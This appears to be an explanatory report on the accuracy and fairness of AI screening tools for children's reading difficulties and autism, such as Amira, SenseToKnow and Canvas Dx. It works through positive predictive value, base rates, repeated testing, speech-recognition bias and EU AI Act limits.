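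The medical exception is narrower than it sounds. The European Commission lists the detection of autism among the medical uses of emotion recognition, but the Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as allowing therapeutic uses only in devices with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. The exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being, such as stress, so calling a mood tracker a wellness tool would not exempt it. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing cheating or theft. A school that relies on either exception has to limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and cannot reuse the data for another purpose.

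The scope of the ban remains unclear in several respects. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether it covers a system that identifies emotions but whose main job is something else, such as supervising a test. It also doubts whether the ban extends to intentions, such as the intention to drop out of school, which the Commission's guidelines include but the article does not mention. The ban would not cover Nevada's dropout score either way, because the score relies on school records rather than biometric data. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot settle these points.

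The definition of "biometric" matters in New Mexico too. Willis reported that the state's education department says Amira's recordings are not biometric voiceprints. Guy and DeRadke call them biometric data. Both sides could be right under different definitions. EU data-protection law counts a measurement as biometric only if it can uniquely identify a person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and under the Commission's interpretation it can cover voice measurements that would not identify the speaker.

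The Act also prohibits predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The European Commission considers it likely unlawful for police to use a system that scores young children and adolescents for future violence or property crime, partly from the risk scores of their siblings, friends or parents, and then to refer them to youth care services. The ban does not cover scores that predict whether a child will drop out of school, even if they use information about the child's household, because leaving school is not a crime.

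For most other uses in education, the Act sets conditions instead of a ban. It classes systems that decide admissions or assign students to institutions as high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that this is because they may determine the course of a person's education and career.

### Where the views agree

Almost everyone wants these products tested before children use them. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, argues that districts should buy an AI product for teaching, testing or monitoring children only if it has passed a bias test. An evaluator would give the tool pieces of student work that differ only in the student's name and signs of background, then compare the responses. Districts could add this to the privacy checks most already run before buying software. Casap, who would keep Amira,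 also thinks questions about accents deserve "vendor testing and public answers, not a shrug". Swapping names on written work would reveal little about a tool like Amira, so the evaluator would need recordings of children with different accents reading the same passage equally well.

No one cited here argues that software alone should decide a child's future. Casap describes the screener as "a machine enabling judgment, not replacing it", and New Mexico's education department told Romero that Amira makes no decisions about teaching. Knox explains that Oklahoma law bars AI tools from being the primary basis for a grade, or for a decision to promote a student or hold one back. The word "primary" is loose enough that a teacher who accepts every flag without checking could still claim to have made the decision.

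Supporters of default screening and of prior consent also agree that parents should know about the assessment. The department told Romero that it welcomed help in creating "transparent communication with families". The two groups disagree about whether telling parents is enough, which is one of six questions that divide the four views.

1. How often is a flag wrong, and for which children? Default screening needs a test that works on everyone, while the medical approach needs one that works on children who already worry someone.
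2. What does a wrong flag cost, compared with a missed child? Casap fears the missed child most, and critics of dropout scores fear the label.
3. Who may give permission? The state, the district, the parent and the child all have some claim.
4. How long should anyone keep recordings and scores? Checking a disputed result requires a record, and the record is what many parents object to.
5. Does accuracy hold after a system goes into use? A test that passes before purchase can still drift.
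6. Does human review catch mistakes? All four views rely on people to make the final decision, so all four are in difficulty if those people simply follow the software.

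## How often a flag is wrong

The same screener can have very different positive predictive values (PPVs), depending on how common the need is among the children tested. This matters a lot for autism tools, which researchers have tried on groups where one child in ten was autistic and on groups where more than half were.

### From accuracy to the chance that a flag is right

The share of all children who get a correct flag is the sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. The share who get a false flag is the false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) multiplied by the share of children without the need. The PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

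PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 10 in 100 children have the need, a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. The PPV, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 8 out of 17, or 47 percent.

The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a child has the need by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For this test, the ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. With a base rate of 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 8 to 9.

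About 1 in 31 American children has an autism diagnosis by age eight, so the odds before any flag are 1 to 30. A flag has to multiply those odds by 30 to be as likely right as wrong. None of the autism tools below comes close.

### SenseToKnow in clinics and at home

Perochon and colleagues reported that their tablet app had a sensitivity of 87.8 percent, a specificity of 80.8 percent and a PPV of 40.6 percent. In the main comparison, the app flagged 43 of the 49 autistic toddlers and 63 of the 328 whom the researchers considered typical, so 43 of the 106 flagged toddlers were autistic. These figures leave out the other 98 of the study's 475 toddlers, who had a developmental or language delay but not autism.

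A clinic cannot leave these children out, because it does not yet know who they are. With the 98 included, the app flagged 40 of the 49 autistic toddlers and 83 of the other 426, which lowers the PPV to 32.5 percent. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each comparison, which may be why the number of autistic toddlers flagged also changed.

An autism flag on a child who has only a language delay is wrong, but it may still lead to useful help. Perochon and colleagues also calculated accuracy by counting a flag as correct if the child had autism or another delay. On that measure, 56 percent of flags were correct, but the app missed 68 of the 147 children with autism or another delay.

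The toddlers in the study were also more likely to be autistic than toddlers in general. Of the 754 families the researchers invited, 214 declined, and parents who already had concerns may have been more willing to join. If 1 in 31 toddlers is autistic, the app's reported accuracy gives a PPV of about 13 percent. Among 3,100 toddlers, it would flag 88 of the 100 who are autistic and 576 of the 3,000 who are not. Perochon and colleagues made a similar adjustment, assuming that 2 percent of toddlers are autistic, and got a PPV of 8.8 percent, but their abstract gives only the unadjusted 40.6 percent.

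The app study compares its PPV of 40.6 percent with 14.6 percent for M-CHAT, the questionnaire that American clinics commonly use to screen toddlers for autism. The M-CHAT figure comes from a study of more than 25,000 children in ordinary primary care, where autism was far rarer than in the app study. At a base rate of about 2 percent, the app's PPV is 8.8 percent, lower than the questionnaire's. But the app finds many more of the autistic children, with a sensitivity of 88 percent compared with 39 percent for the questionnaire.

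Combining the two tools raised the PPV in the app study to 63.4 percent, or 19.7 percent after the adjustment. Part of that gain comes from how the researchers defined typical children. With two exceptions, they counted a child as typical only if no questionnaire score was raised, so the questionnaire was bound to produce few false positives.

The figures for missed children are uncertain too. Only toddlers who had a raised questionnaire score, or whose parent or doctor had a concern, were offered a full autism evaluation. For the others, the researchers checked health records up to age four. An autistic child whom nobody had noticed by then would count as typical, so the study would record a correct flag as a false positive and a missed case as a correct result.

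The app did better in a later study, in which parents used it at home on their own phones and tablets. Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, tested 620 toddlers, of whom 188 later received an autism diagnosis. Sensitivity was 83.0 percent, specificity 93.3 percent and PPV 84.3 percent.

The PPV doubled partly because a much larger share of the children in the home group were autistic. If the app had been only as accurate at home as in the clinics, the home group's base rate of 30 percent would have raised the PPV from 41 to about 67 percent. The rest of the rise came from better specificity, which would also raise the PPV in other groups if it held up there. If 1 in 31 children were autistic, the home results would give a PPV of about 29 percent. That is more than twice what the clinic results would give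 at the same base rate, but most flags would still be wrong.

### Canvas Dx in practice

Canvas Dx, which clinicians prescribe when someone is already worried about a child's development, has the highest PPV of these autism tools. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, gives the device's results in ordinary use, based on an analysis by its manufacturer, Cognoa, of the first 254 completed prescriptions. The device returned a definite answer for 63 percent of the children, with a PPV of 92.4 percent. Of all 254 children, 54.7 percent were autistic.

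| Device's result | Autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 110 | 9 |
| Indeterminate | 28 | 66 |
| Negative | 1 | 40 |

Among the 160 children who got a definite result, sensitivity was 99.1 percent and specificity was 81.6 percent. The sensitivity is that high because it excludes the 28 autistic children whose result was indeterminate. With them included, 79 percent of the autistic children got a positive result. Whether those 28 were missed depends on what their clinicians did next.

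The device is not authorised for screening all children. If a health service used it that way, and 1 in 31 of the children with a definite answer were autistic, then at the same sensitivity and specificity, about 15 percent of the children it flagged would be autistic.

That estimate is rough, partly because the device didn't give every child a definite answer. It gave one to 80 percent of the autistic children but only 43 percent of the others, so autism would be more common among children with a definite answer than among all those tested. If the same pattern held in general screening, the PPV would be about 25 percent. The specificity is also uncertain because it is based on just 49 children. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 71 to 92 percent, and that range alone could move the 15 percent estimate to anywhere between 10 and 30 percent.

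Children in the general population would also differ from those in the analysis. Most of the non-autistic children in the analysis showed signs of another developmental condition, which probably made them harder to tell apart from autistic children than typical children are. The device might therefore wrongly flag fewer children in the general population. It might also miss more autistic children, because those nobody has worried about are likely to have subtler signs.

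At least two specialists, who did not know the device's answer, judged each child from the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used. The figures therefore measure the device's agreement with these specialists, which is a weaker check than comparing its answers with in-person examinations.

An earlier trial of Canvas Dx, with 425 children of whom 29 percent were autistic, found a PPV of 80.8 percent. The PPV was higher in later practice almost entirely because a larger share of the children who got a definite answer were autistic, 69 percent compared with 47 percent in the trial. Applying the trial's accuracy to the later group gives a PPV of 91 percent. *Digital Mental Health* describes the later results as improved performance, and the device did give definite answers far more often than in the trial, where 32 percent of children got one.

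The table puts the autism results on the same footing. The Canvas Dx row covers only children with a definite answer.

| Study | Share autistic | PPV in the study | A flag multiplies the odds by | PPV at 1 in 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow in clinics, without the 98 | 13% | 41% | 4.6 | 13% |
| SenseToKnow in clinics, all children | 10% | 33% | 4.2 | 12% |
| SenseToKnow at home | 30% | 84% | 12.4 | 29% |
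| Canvas Dx in practice | 69% | 92% | 5.4 | 15% |

Canvas Dx has the highest positive predictive value (PPV) when each tool is measured in its own study, but a flag from SenseToKnow used at home multiplies the odds of autism by more than twice as much as a Canvas Dx flag does. Ranking the tools by their published PPVs would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

### What the Korean study cannot show

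South Korean researchers built an automated screener that needs only three home videos, each under a minute long. In the videos, the child responds to their name, imitates an adult and plays with a ball. *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (2025) covers 253 autistic and 257 typically developing children from nine hospitals. The software classified 75 percent of them correctly.

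We can't tell from the study how often a flag would be wrong in use, because half the children in it were autistic, a far higher share than in a nursery or a doctor's waiting room. The 75 percent accuracy is also hard to interpret outside the study. If 1 in 31 children is autistic, a program that never flagged anyone would classify 97 percent of children correctly. If the Korean software's sensitivity and specificity were both about 75 percent, about 9 percent of the children it flagged in that population would be autistic.

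The comparison group also leaves out the children a screener is most likely to confuse with autistic children, such as those with a language delay. The SenseToKnow results suggest that leaving them out can make a screener look more accurate. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen autistic child scores higher than a randomly chosen child from the comparison group. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. SenseToKnow's AUC was 0.90 against typical children but 0.83 against children with other delays. The Korean software's AUC was 0.83 against typical children, so it could well be lower against children with other delays.

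The design still makes sense for an early test of a new method, since software that cannot separate these two groups is not worth trying on a mix of children who are harder to tell apart. The test shows that the videos contain useful information about autism.

### Amira's published accuracy

Weak reading is much more common than autism, so a flag from a reading screener is more likely to be right than one from an equally accurate autism screener. Amira Learning compared its overall reading score with the NWEA test for roughly 8,000 children in each grade from kindergarten to third. Children who scored in the lowest 20 percent on the NWEA test counted as having the need. The last column below gives the PPV if a fifth of the children tested have the need.

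| Grade | Season | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | Autumn | 0.77 | 0.80 | 49% |
| Kindergarten | Spring | 0.84 | 0.82 | 54% |
| First | Autumn | 0.82 | 0.87 | 61% |
| First | Spring | 0.81 | 0.89 | 65% |
| Second | Autumn | 0.80 | 0.88 | 63% |
| Second | Spring | 0.84 | 0.91 | 70% |
| Third | Autumn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Third | Spring | 0.84 | 0.91 | 70% |

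The youngest children get the least reliable flags. In the autumn of kindergarten, about half the flags are wrong, and the test misses nearly a quarter of the children who will finish the year as weak readers. Many children have only just started school at that point, so there is little reading to measure.

Flags are more accurate by spring partly because the test then comes shortly before the one whose result it predicts, whereas in autumn that result is several months away. The autumn figures may also understate the test's accuracy. If a school tutors a flagged child, who then finishes the year above the cutoff, the study counts the flag as a false positive even though it led to help the child needed.

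The study has other limitations as evidence for New Mexico. Nearly three-quarters of the kindergartners and first-graders came from one district, Baltimore County in Maryland, and none came from New Mexico. The study used norms from 2022 and 2023, before Amira merged with Istation, so it probably describes an earlier version of the test.

Some of the second-grade figures are also inconsistent. Overall accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of weak readers and other children. The winter accuracy of 0.86, sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.90 are possible together only if more than 40 percent of the children were weak readers. The autumn figures imply no more than about 25 percent. Either the two seasons covered quite different groups of children or at least one number is wrong.

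The biggest gap concerns dyslexia. Amira Learning's technical guide refers readers to its chapter on accuracy for evidence on the dyslexia risk index. That chapter compares the overall reading score and several subscores, such as letter sounds and rapid naming, with other reading tests. It gives no sensitivity or specificity for the index, and no child in the study had a dyslexia assessment. A parent told that a child is "at risk" of dyslexia cannot judge from these figures how likely the flag is to be correct.

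Amira Learning writes that the National Center on Intensive Intervention, a US body that rates screening tests, gave its test's accuracy the highest ratings. The company says the top standard requires a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 0.8, and that every result from kindergarten to third grade meets it except the one for kindergarten in autumn. The centre rates evidence that test makers submit, which is a useful check on method but is different from independent researchers testing New Mexico's children and following them up.

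### Nine tests, and rules that combine them

All these figures describe a single test, but New Mexico's standard schedule adds up to nine by the end of second grade.

Suppose the specificity is 90 percent, so each test wrongly flags 10 percent of the children who don't have the need it tests for. If the errors always fall on the same children, the share wrongly flagged at least once stays at 10 percent however many tests are given. If the errors are independent, it rises to 27 percent after three tests (1 − 0.9³) and 61 percent after nine.

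PPV can fall sharply if a school tests children repeatedly and treats even one flag as a sign of need. With a base rate of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent, one test has a PPV of 47 percent. After nine independent tests, the school would have flagged nearly every child with the need, but only about 15 percent of the children it had flagged would have it.

Real errors fall between these extremes. For Amira, first-graders' scores on two tests within two weeks had a correlation of 0.86, which allows a rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve and the school flags the lowest 30 percent, about a quarter of the children flagged on the first test would not be flagged on the second. Few children's reading changes that much in two weeks, so most of the changes in who is flagged would be noise.

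Better evidence on repeated screening comes from autism questionnaires, which involve no AI. In *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond*, Gangi, Parikh and colleagues (2026) followed 1,641 children whose parents answered questionnaires online at five ages between 6 and 24 months. By the end, 99 had an autism diagnosis. One of the questionnaires, M-CHAT-R, wrongly flagged 150 children at 18 months and 43 at 24 months, including 26 who were wrongly flagged both times. If the errors had been independent, about four children would have been wrongly flagged twice, so the errors tended to repeat. Even so, most of the children wrongly flagged at 18 months were not flagged again.

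How a school or clinic uses the two results changes the error rates more than most improvements to a test would. The table shows four possible rules. The last two add a second questionnaire, the Infant-Toddler Checklist.

| Rule for a flag | Autistic children caught | Children wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT-R positive at either age | 73% | 167 | 30% |
| M-CHAT-R positive at both ages | 43% | 26 | 60% |
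| Either questionnaire positive, at either age | 88% | 224 | 26% |
| Either questionnaire positive, at both ages | 51% | 45 | 50% |

Gangi and colleagues favour the looser rules, which have the highest AUC. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so choosing by AUC weights the two equally, as SenseToKnow's threshold does. Clinics could also do better than the table suggests, because they are supposed to follow a positive M-CHAT-R with an interview that rules out false positives. The researchers ignored the interview results to miss as few autistic children as possible.

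Reading screeners also flag children on any one of several measures. The Nebraska Department of Education's *Amira Threshold Levels* for 2025–26 lists two measures for kindergarten and first grade, the dyslexia risk index and the overall reading score, and adds a measure of reading aloud for second and third grade. A child who scores "at risk" on any one of them counts as at risk of reading difficulty. The table sets thresholds for the beginning, middle and end of the year, so a third-grader has nine chances to be flagged each year.

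If all nine had a specificity of 90 percent and independent errors, 61 percent of third-graders without a reading difficulty would be flagged at some point in the year. The real share must be well below that because the measures overlap. Fluency in reading aloud, for example, is a major part of the overall score. But the rule flags many children even on a single occasion. The threshold for the overall score is the 24th percentile, so that measure alone flags about 24 percent of a nationally typical group. With the same threshold for reading aloud, the two measures together flag between 24 and 42 percent, and the dyslexia index may add more.

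Amira's published accuracy does not apply to Nebraska's rule. The company tested one score with a threshold at the 30th percentile, while Nebraska uses a stricter threshold for that score and also flags children on other measures. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but the extra measures increase them, so only a study of the whole rule could show the net effect.

A school can also reduce errors by requiring flags on two out of three tests. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 90 percent and independent errors, this rule would catch 90 percent of the children with the need and wrongly flag only 3 percent of the others. The gain would be smaller in practice because real errors repeat from one test to the next. The school would also have to wait until at least the second test, in winter, to help anyone.

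### What a fall in flags can prove

The share of first-graders flagged in New Mexico fell from 45 percent to 16.7 percent, which Casap treats as a sign that the new test is better. Flag rates alone can support part of that claim.

The number of correct flags cannot exceed the number of children who have the need. If 20 percent of first-graders had signs of dyslexia, at most 20 of every 45 flags from the earlier test could have been correct, and at least 25 were false. The test could have avoided a large number of false positives only if nearly half of all first-graders had signs of dyslexia, which is hard to believe. Casap is therefore very likely right that the test flagged too many children.

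The same reasoning limits how accurate the new test can be. If 20 percent of children have the need and Amira flags 16.7 percent, it must miss at least a sixth of those who have it, even if every flag is correct. If only 10 percent have the need, Amira could flag all of them, but at least 40 percent of its flags would be false.

Between those limits, the flag rate is a very poor guide to accuracy. The table shows two ways flags could fall from 450 to 167 in a hypothetical group of 1,000 first-graders, 150 of whom have the need.

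| | Earlier test | New test, mostly fewer false positives | New test, many more missed children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 135 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 310 | 32 | 87 |
| Missed | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| PPV | 31% | 81% | 48% |

In both cases, the PPV rises and teachers would see fewer false alarms, so they could reasonably conclude that the test had improved. They would not see the 70 missed children in the last column, because the results don't distinguish those children from the others who were not flagged.

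Amira's published accuracy figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. Based on the autumn figures for first grade, the test would flag about 27 percent of a nationally typical group. For it to flag 16.7 percent, only about 5 percent of New Mexico's first-graders could be weak readers by the national standard, which is implausible given the state's low reading scores. The 16.7 percent therefore almost certainly comes from a different score or threshold, most likely the dyslexia index, and the company's guide does not give that index's accuracy.

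Comparison with other states does not help much either. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio Dyslexia Report* says screeners flagged about one-third of children from kindergarten to third grade in 2023–24. That is roughly midway between New Mexico's two figures, but it covers different grades. There is also no reason to treat Ohio's rate as the correct one, since a state can get almost any flag rate by moving the threshold.

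To find the autistic children a test missed, someone has to examine children it did not flag. Gangi and colleagues evaluated a random tenth of the children who had never screened positive, and later surveyed all the families again. They found that M-CHAT-R at 18 months had flagged 63 percent of the autistic children. The figure was 83 percent in a pooled analysis of earlier studies, many of which had looked less thoroughly for missed children.

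New Mexico could do the same by giving a full dyslexia assessment to a random tenth of its unflagged first-graders. In the example above, that would be about 83 of every 1,000 first-graders. About seven of those 83 would have dyslexia that the screening missed if the last column were true, but only one or two would if the fall came mostly from fewer false positives.

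## Which children the errors fall on

An accuracy figure for a whole grade averages over very different children. Suppose a reading screener has a specificity of 90 percent among 1,000 children who don't need reading support. Its specificity could be 92 percent for 900 of them and 72 percent for the other 100, whose accent the software handles badly. The larger group would get 72 false flags and the smaller one 28, so a child in the smaller group would be three and a half times as likely to be falsely flagged.

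### Young voices

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. Most speech models were trained mainly on adult speech, and their error rates rise steeply as children get younger. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) tested several models on about 1,000 American children reading scripted words and sentences. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used model, had an error rate of 17.5 percent for fourth-graders, 37.5 percent for first-graders and 84.6 percent for kindergartners. More than half of the kindergarten errors were words the software added.

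Further training on children's speech, called tuning, narrows the gap. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) and *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) both report error rates by age.

| Test | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, Whisper without tuning | 39% (ages 4–7) | 14% (ages 8–10) |
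| Ying and colleagues, a different model after tuning | 9% (ages 4–7) | 7% (ages 8–10) |
| Li, without tuning | 34% (ages 5–7) | 15% (ages 8–11) |
| Li, after tuning | 15% (ages 5–7) | 8% (ages 8–11) |

The gap between younger and older children in Li's test reflects what they said as well as their age, because the younger children mostly said single words and short phrases while the older ones read longer passages. For three- and four-year-olds, tuning cut the error rate from 58 to about 37 percent, though the test included only 13 of them. Four-year-olds in Albuquerque also use Amira.

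Developers can also reduce the gap by changing how much weight each age group's speech gets in training. Ying and colleagues gave speech from four- to seven-year-olds four times its normal weight, and speech from 11- to 15-year-olds twice its normal weight. The youngest group's error rate fell from 10.5 to 7.8 percent, and the older groups' results improved slightly too.

Tuning a speech recognition model does not guarantee good results in a classroom. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, ran one tuned model on two sets of Dutch recordings. Its error rate was 5.5 percent on clean recordings of native speakers aged 7 to 11, and 70.4 percent on noisy recordings of third-graders who were still learning to read. Noise accounts for some of the difference, but the third-graders also broke words apart and spelled them out. Struggling readers do this, and they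 are the children a reading screener is meant to find.

Speech models also have difficulty with single sounds, and Amira's kindergarten test consists largely of tasks with sounds. *PEDBench* (2026) tested how well speech models detect errors in individual sounds. The best model correctly identified 77.9 percent of 1,502 sounds from real children's speech.

These rates overstate the errors of a reading screener, because the screener is given the words the child is supposed to say. Amira Learning's own comparison with human raters found correlations of 0.95 in kindergarten and 0.98 in first grade.

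### Accents, dialects and speech differences

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarizes research in which commercial speech recognition systems from five large technology companies made more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers. It also covers a study from the Pacific Northwest in which error rates were lowest for Caucasian American English, higher for African American English, higher still for Yakama English, and highest for Chicano English. These studies did not focus on children, so the gaps among first-graders may be larger or smaller.

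*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found more misrecognition where speakers dropped a consonant from the end of a word or shortened "-ing". A child who reads "cold" as "col'" may have read it correctly in their own dialect, but a screener could count an error. Lenient scoring, on the other hand, can miss real errors. *KIRA* (2026), which presents a new reading screener, notes that a child who says "dog" with the wrong vowel can still be marked correct, which hides a pattern a clinician would notice.

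The findings are less uniform for second-language speakers. According to *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), studies seem to agree that systems recognize children less well, and most, but not all, find the same for non-native speakers. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites a study in which systems recognized non-native speakers less well if their first language was tonal, that is, one in which pitch changes the meaning of words. One figure for all English learners could hide that difference. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that gaps can widen while average error falls, so a better average does not prove that a gap has closed.

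Errors may be most common for children with speech disorders. *Finding My Voice* (2025) reports a word error rate of 84 percent for these children, but attributes much of it to the material, lists of unrelated words. Amira also uses single words and made-up words. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), error rates were higher for children with more severe signs of autism, both among those aged eight or under and among older children.

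### What Amira's bias tests can detect

Amira Learning checks individual questions for bias by comparing children from two groups who have the same estimated ability. If one group still does worse on a question, the question may be biased. This method is called differential item functioning.

In the technical guide's 2020 results, 2 of 124 kindergarten questions worked differently for boys and girls, 6 for Black and White children, and 1 for Hispanic and White children. The rates in first and second grade were also at or below 5 percent, about what chance might produce. The company removed the affected questions.

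This test can find a vocabulary question that uses a word less familiar to one group, but not a bias that affects every question, because the ability estimate comes from the same answers. Suppose the software rejects one in ten correct answers from children with a certain accent. A child with that accent who answers 80 of 100 questions correctly then scores 72. The test compares that child with others who scored 72, and their results on each question look much alike.

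The published results cover only sex and those three racial or ethnic groups. They include no separate results for English learners, children with disabilities or Native American children, an important omission for New Mexico. Some tasks had only about 220 children, too few to detect modest differences. The company added new questions in 2025, and the guide describes bias checks as part of that process but doesn't give the results.

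The guide compares software with human raters for English learners and reports correlations of 0.97 in kindergarten, 0.91 in first grade and 0.98 in second. But correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the software gave every English learner ten points less than a human rater would, the correlation would still be perfect. The guide does not report the average difference between software and human scores in each group, which would reveal such a gap. It also gives no separate figures for children with speech or hearing impairments, because the company had too few of them.

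### Norms and English learners

Even with perfect speech recognition, a screening tool can flag some groups of children more often than others, because the company sets the threshold using the scores of a comparison group, called the norm group. Suppose that being new to English lowers a group's scores by half a standard deviation without changing anyone's risk of dyslexia. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 30 percent of the norm group will flag about 49 percent of this group. The additional children flagged may need help with reading English but not have dyslexia.

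Amira Learning describes its norm sample as nationally representative and counts the children by grade, season, district and state. The chapter does not break them down by home language or English proficiency.

*English Learners' Performance on a Measure of Dyslexia Risk* (Rhinehart and Gotlieb, 2023) tested whether another digital screener, EarlyBird, flagged English learners more often than other children. The researchers gave it to 54 first-graders at one California school, where about 95 percent of students were Latino. It flagged 10 of the 23 English learners (43 percent) and 8 of the 31 other children (26 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The researchers concluded that schools should move towards screening English learners early.

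The study is too small to be very reassuring. Its results are compatible with a flag rate for English learners anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 43 points higher. A study would need more than 100 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 17 points. Rhinehart and Gotlieb themselves call the gap a practical concern.

EarlyBird based its flag on three tasks: following spoken directions, finding rhymes and repeating made-up words. English learners did significantly worse at the rhyming task, which used English words. None of the children had a dyslexia assessment, so nobody knows whether the additional flags were wrong.

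### When the diagnosis is unequal

Researchers usually check a flag against a diagnosis, but some families get a diagnosis far more easily than others. In a survey that Rhinehart and Gotlieb cite, 75 percent of parents of children with dyslexia had at least a bachelor's degree. Most said they had paid for an evaluation because the school had not responded adequately when they asked for one.

Missed diagnoses can make a good screener look bad. Suppose there are two groups of 100 children, each with 10 who have dyslexia. Specialists have diagnosed all 10 in the first group but only 6 in the second. A perfect screener would flag all 20, but a study that relies on diagnoses would count 4 false positives in the second group. A screener that flagged only the 16 diagnosed children would get a perfect score while missing 4 children in the group that already had less help.

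Late diagnosis causes a similar problem in studies with a short follow-up. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* cites research linking attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder to a later autism diagnosis in about 20 percent of children who have both conditions, with average delays of 12 to 20 months.

### SenseToKnow by sex, race and ethnicity

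Perochon and colleagues reported that their autism app had similar sensitivity across groups. The counts below leave out toddlers with other delays, and Hispanic children also appear in the rows for race.

| Group | Autistic toddlers flagged | Typical toddlers wrongly flagged | PPV in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 10 of 11 | 28 of 170 (16%) | 26% |
| Boys | 33 of 38 | 35 of 158 (22%) | 49% |
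| White | 19 of 23 | 44 of 255 (17%) | 30% |
| Black | 10 of 11 | 13 of 28 (46%) | 43% |
| Other or more than one race | 14 of 15 | 6 of 45 (13%) | 70% |
| Hispanic | 12 of 13 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 86% |

The sensitivities are similar, but the study included only 11 autistic Black toddlers, so the true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 59 to nearly 100 percent. The app wrongly flagged 46 percent of typical Black toddlers and 17 percent of typical White ones, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The camera software may have measured some children less accurately, or some of the 13 Black toddlers counted as typical may have been autistic without a diagnosis. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

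The abstract mentions only the similar sensitivity. A later review, *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, describes the app's performance as consistent across sexes and racial groups, but this is not true of its false positives.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

After Perochon and colleagues adjusted both groups to the same population base rate of autism, the app's PPV, the share of its flags that were right, was 4.0 percent for Black toddlers and 9.2 percent for White toddlers. The unadjusted PPV was higher for Black toddlers, at 43 percent compared with 30 percent, because 28 percent of the Black toddlers in this comparison were autistic but only 8 percent of the White ones.

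When base rates differ between groups, equal error rates produce unequal positive predictive values (PPVs), the share of flagged children who are flagged correctly. For example, if a tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent in two groups of 1,000 children each, its PPV will be higher in the group with the higher base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the need | 200 | 50 |
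| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 67% | 30% |

To raise group B's PPV to 67 percent at the same sensitivity, the test could wrongly flag only 20 of its 950 children without the need. The false-positive rate would then be 2 percent in group B and 10 percent in group A. Unless the test had no false positives, the two groups could have the same PPV and the same false-positive rate only if sensitivity differed. If group B's results stayed as in the table, the test would have to catch just 34 of the 200 children with the need in group A.

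Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more. If false-positive rates are equal, children who don't have the need are no more likely to be flagged by mistake because of their group. If PPV is equal, a teacher can give every flag the same weight. Differences in base rates do not justify every gap, though. The gap in SenseToKnow's false-positive rates is a difference in how the app performed on typical children. Wisconsin's dropout predictions likewise performed worse on Black and Hispanic students who did not drop out, giving them more false alarms.

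### Human referral is unequal too

Identification would still be unfair without the software. Perochon and colleagues cite research showing that the usual parent questionnaire for autism is less accurate in ordinary clinics, particularly for girls and children of colour, partly because paediatricians often skip the follow-up interview. Their app correctly flagged nine autistic toddlers whom the questionnaire had missed.

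Rhinehart and Gotlieb describe similar problems in identifying learning disabilities. Some teachers hesitate to screen English learners because weak English can resemble dyslexia, but a child with dyslexia who has to wait may miss the years when help works best. A study of thousands of children in one state found that once schools screened everyone, family income did not significantly predict which children were identified with dyslexia.

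That is good evidence for testing every child but weaker evidence for speech-scoring software, since a test given by teachers to every child might have done the same. Human scoring can also vary by language. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025), a speech therapist re-assessing stories told by four- and five-year-olds scored 80 percent for Afrikaans and 70 percent for isiXhosa. A fair comparison would use the software and the human method on the same children and check both against a careful assessment.

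### What a deployer would have to publish

A state or company could settle most of this with data on each group it serves, defined by age, sex, race, home language, English proficiency and disability, with dialect included where possible. It would need to publish:

1. How many children it assessed and flagged, and how many sessions failed or gave an indeterminate result.
2. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV, with margins of error, for the exact flag and threshold that schools use. The reference should be a full assessment in a suitable language, given to flagged children and a random sample of the others.
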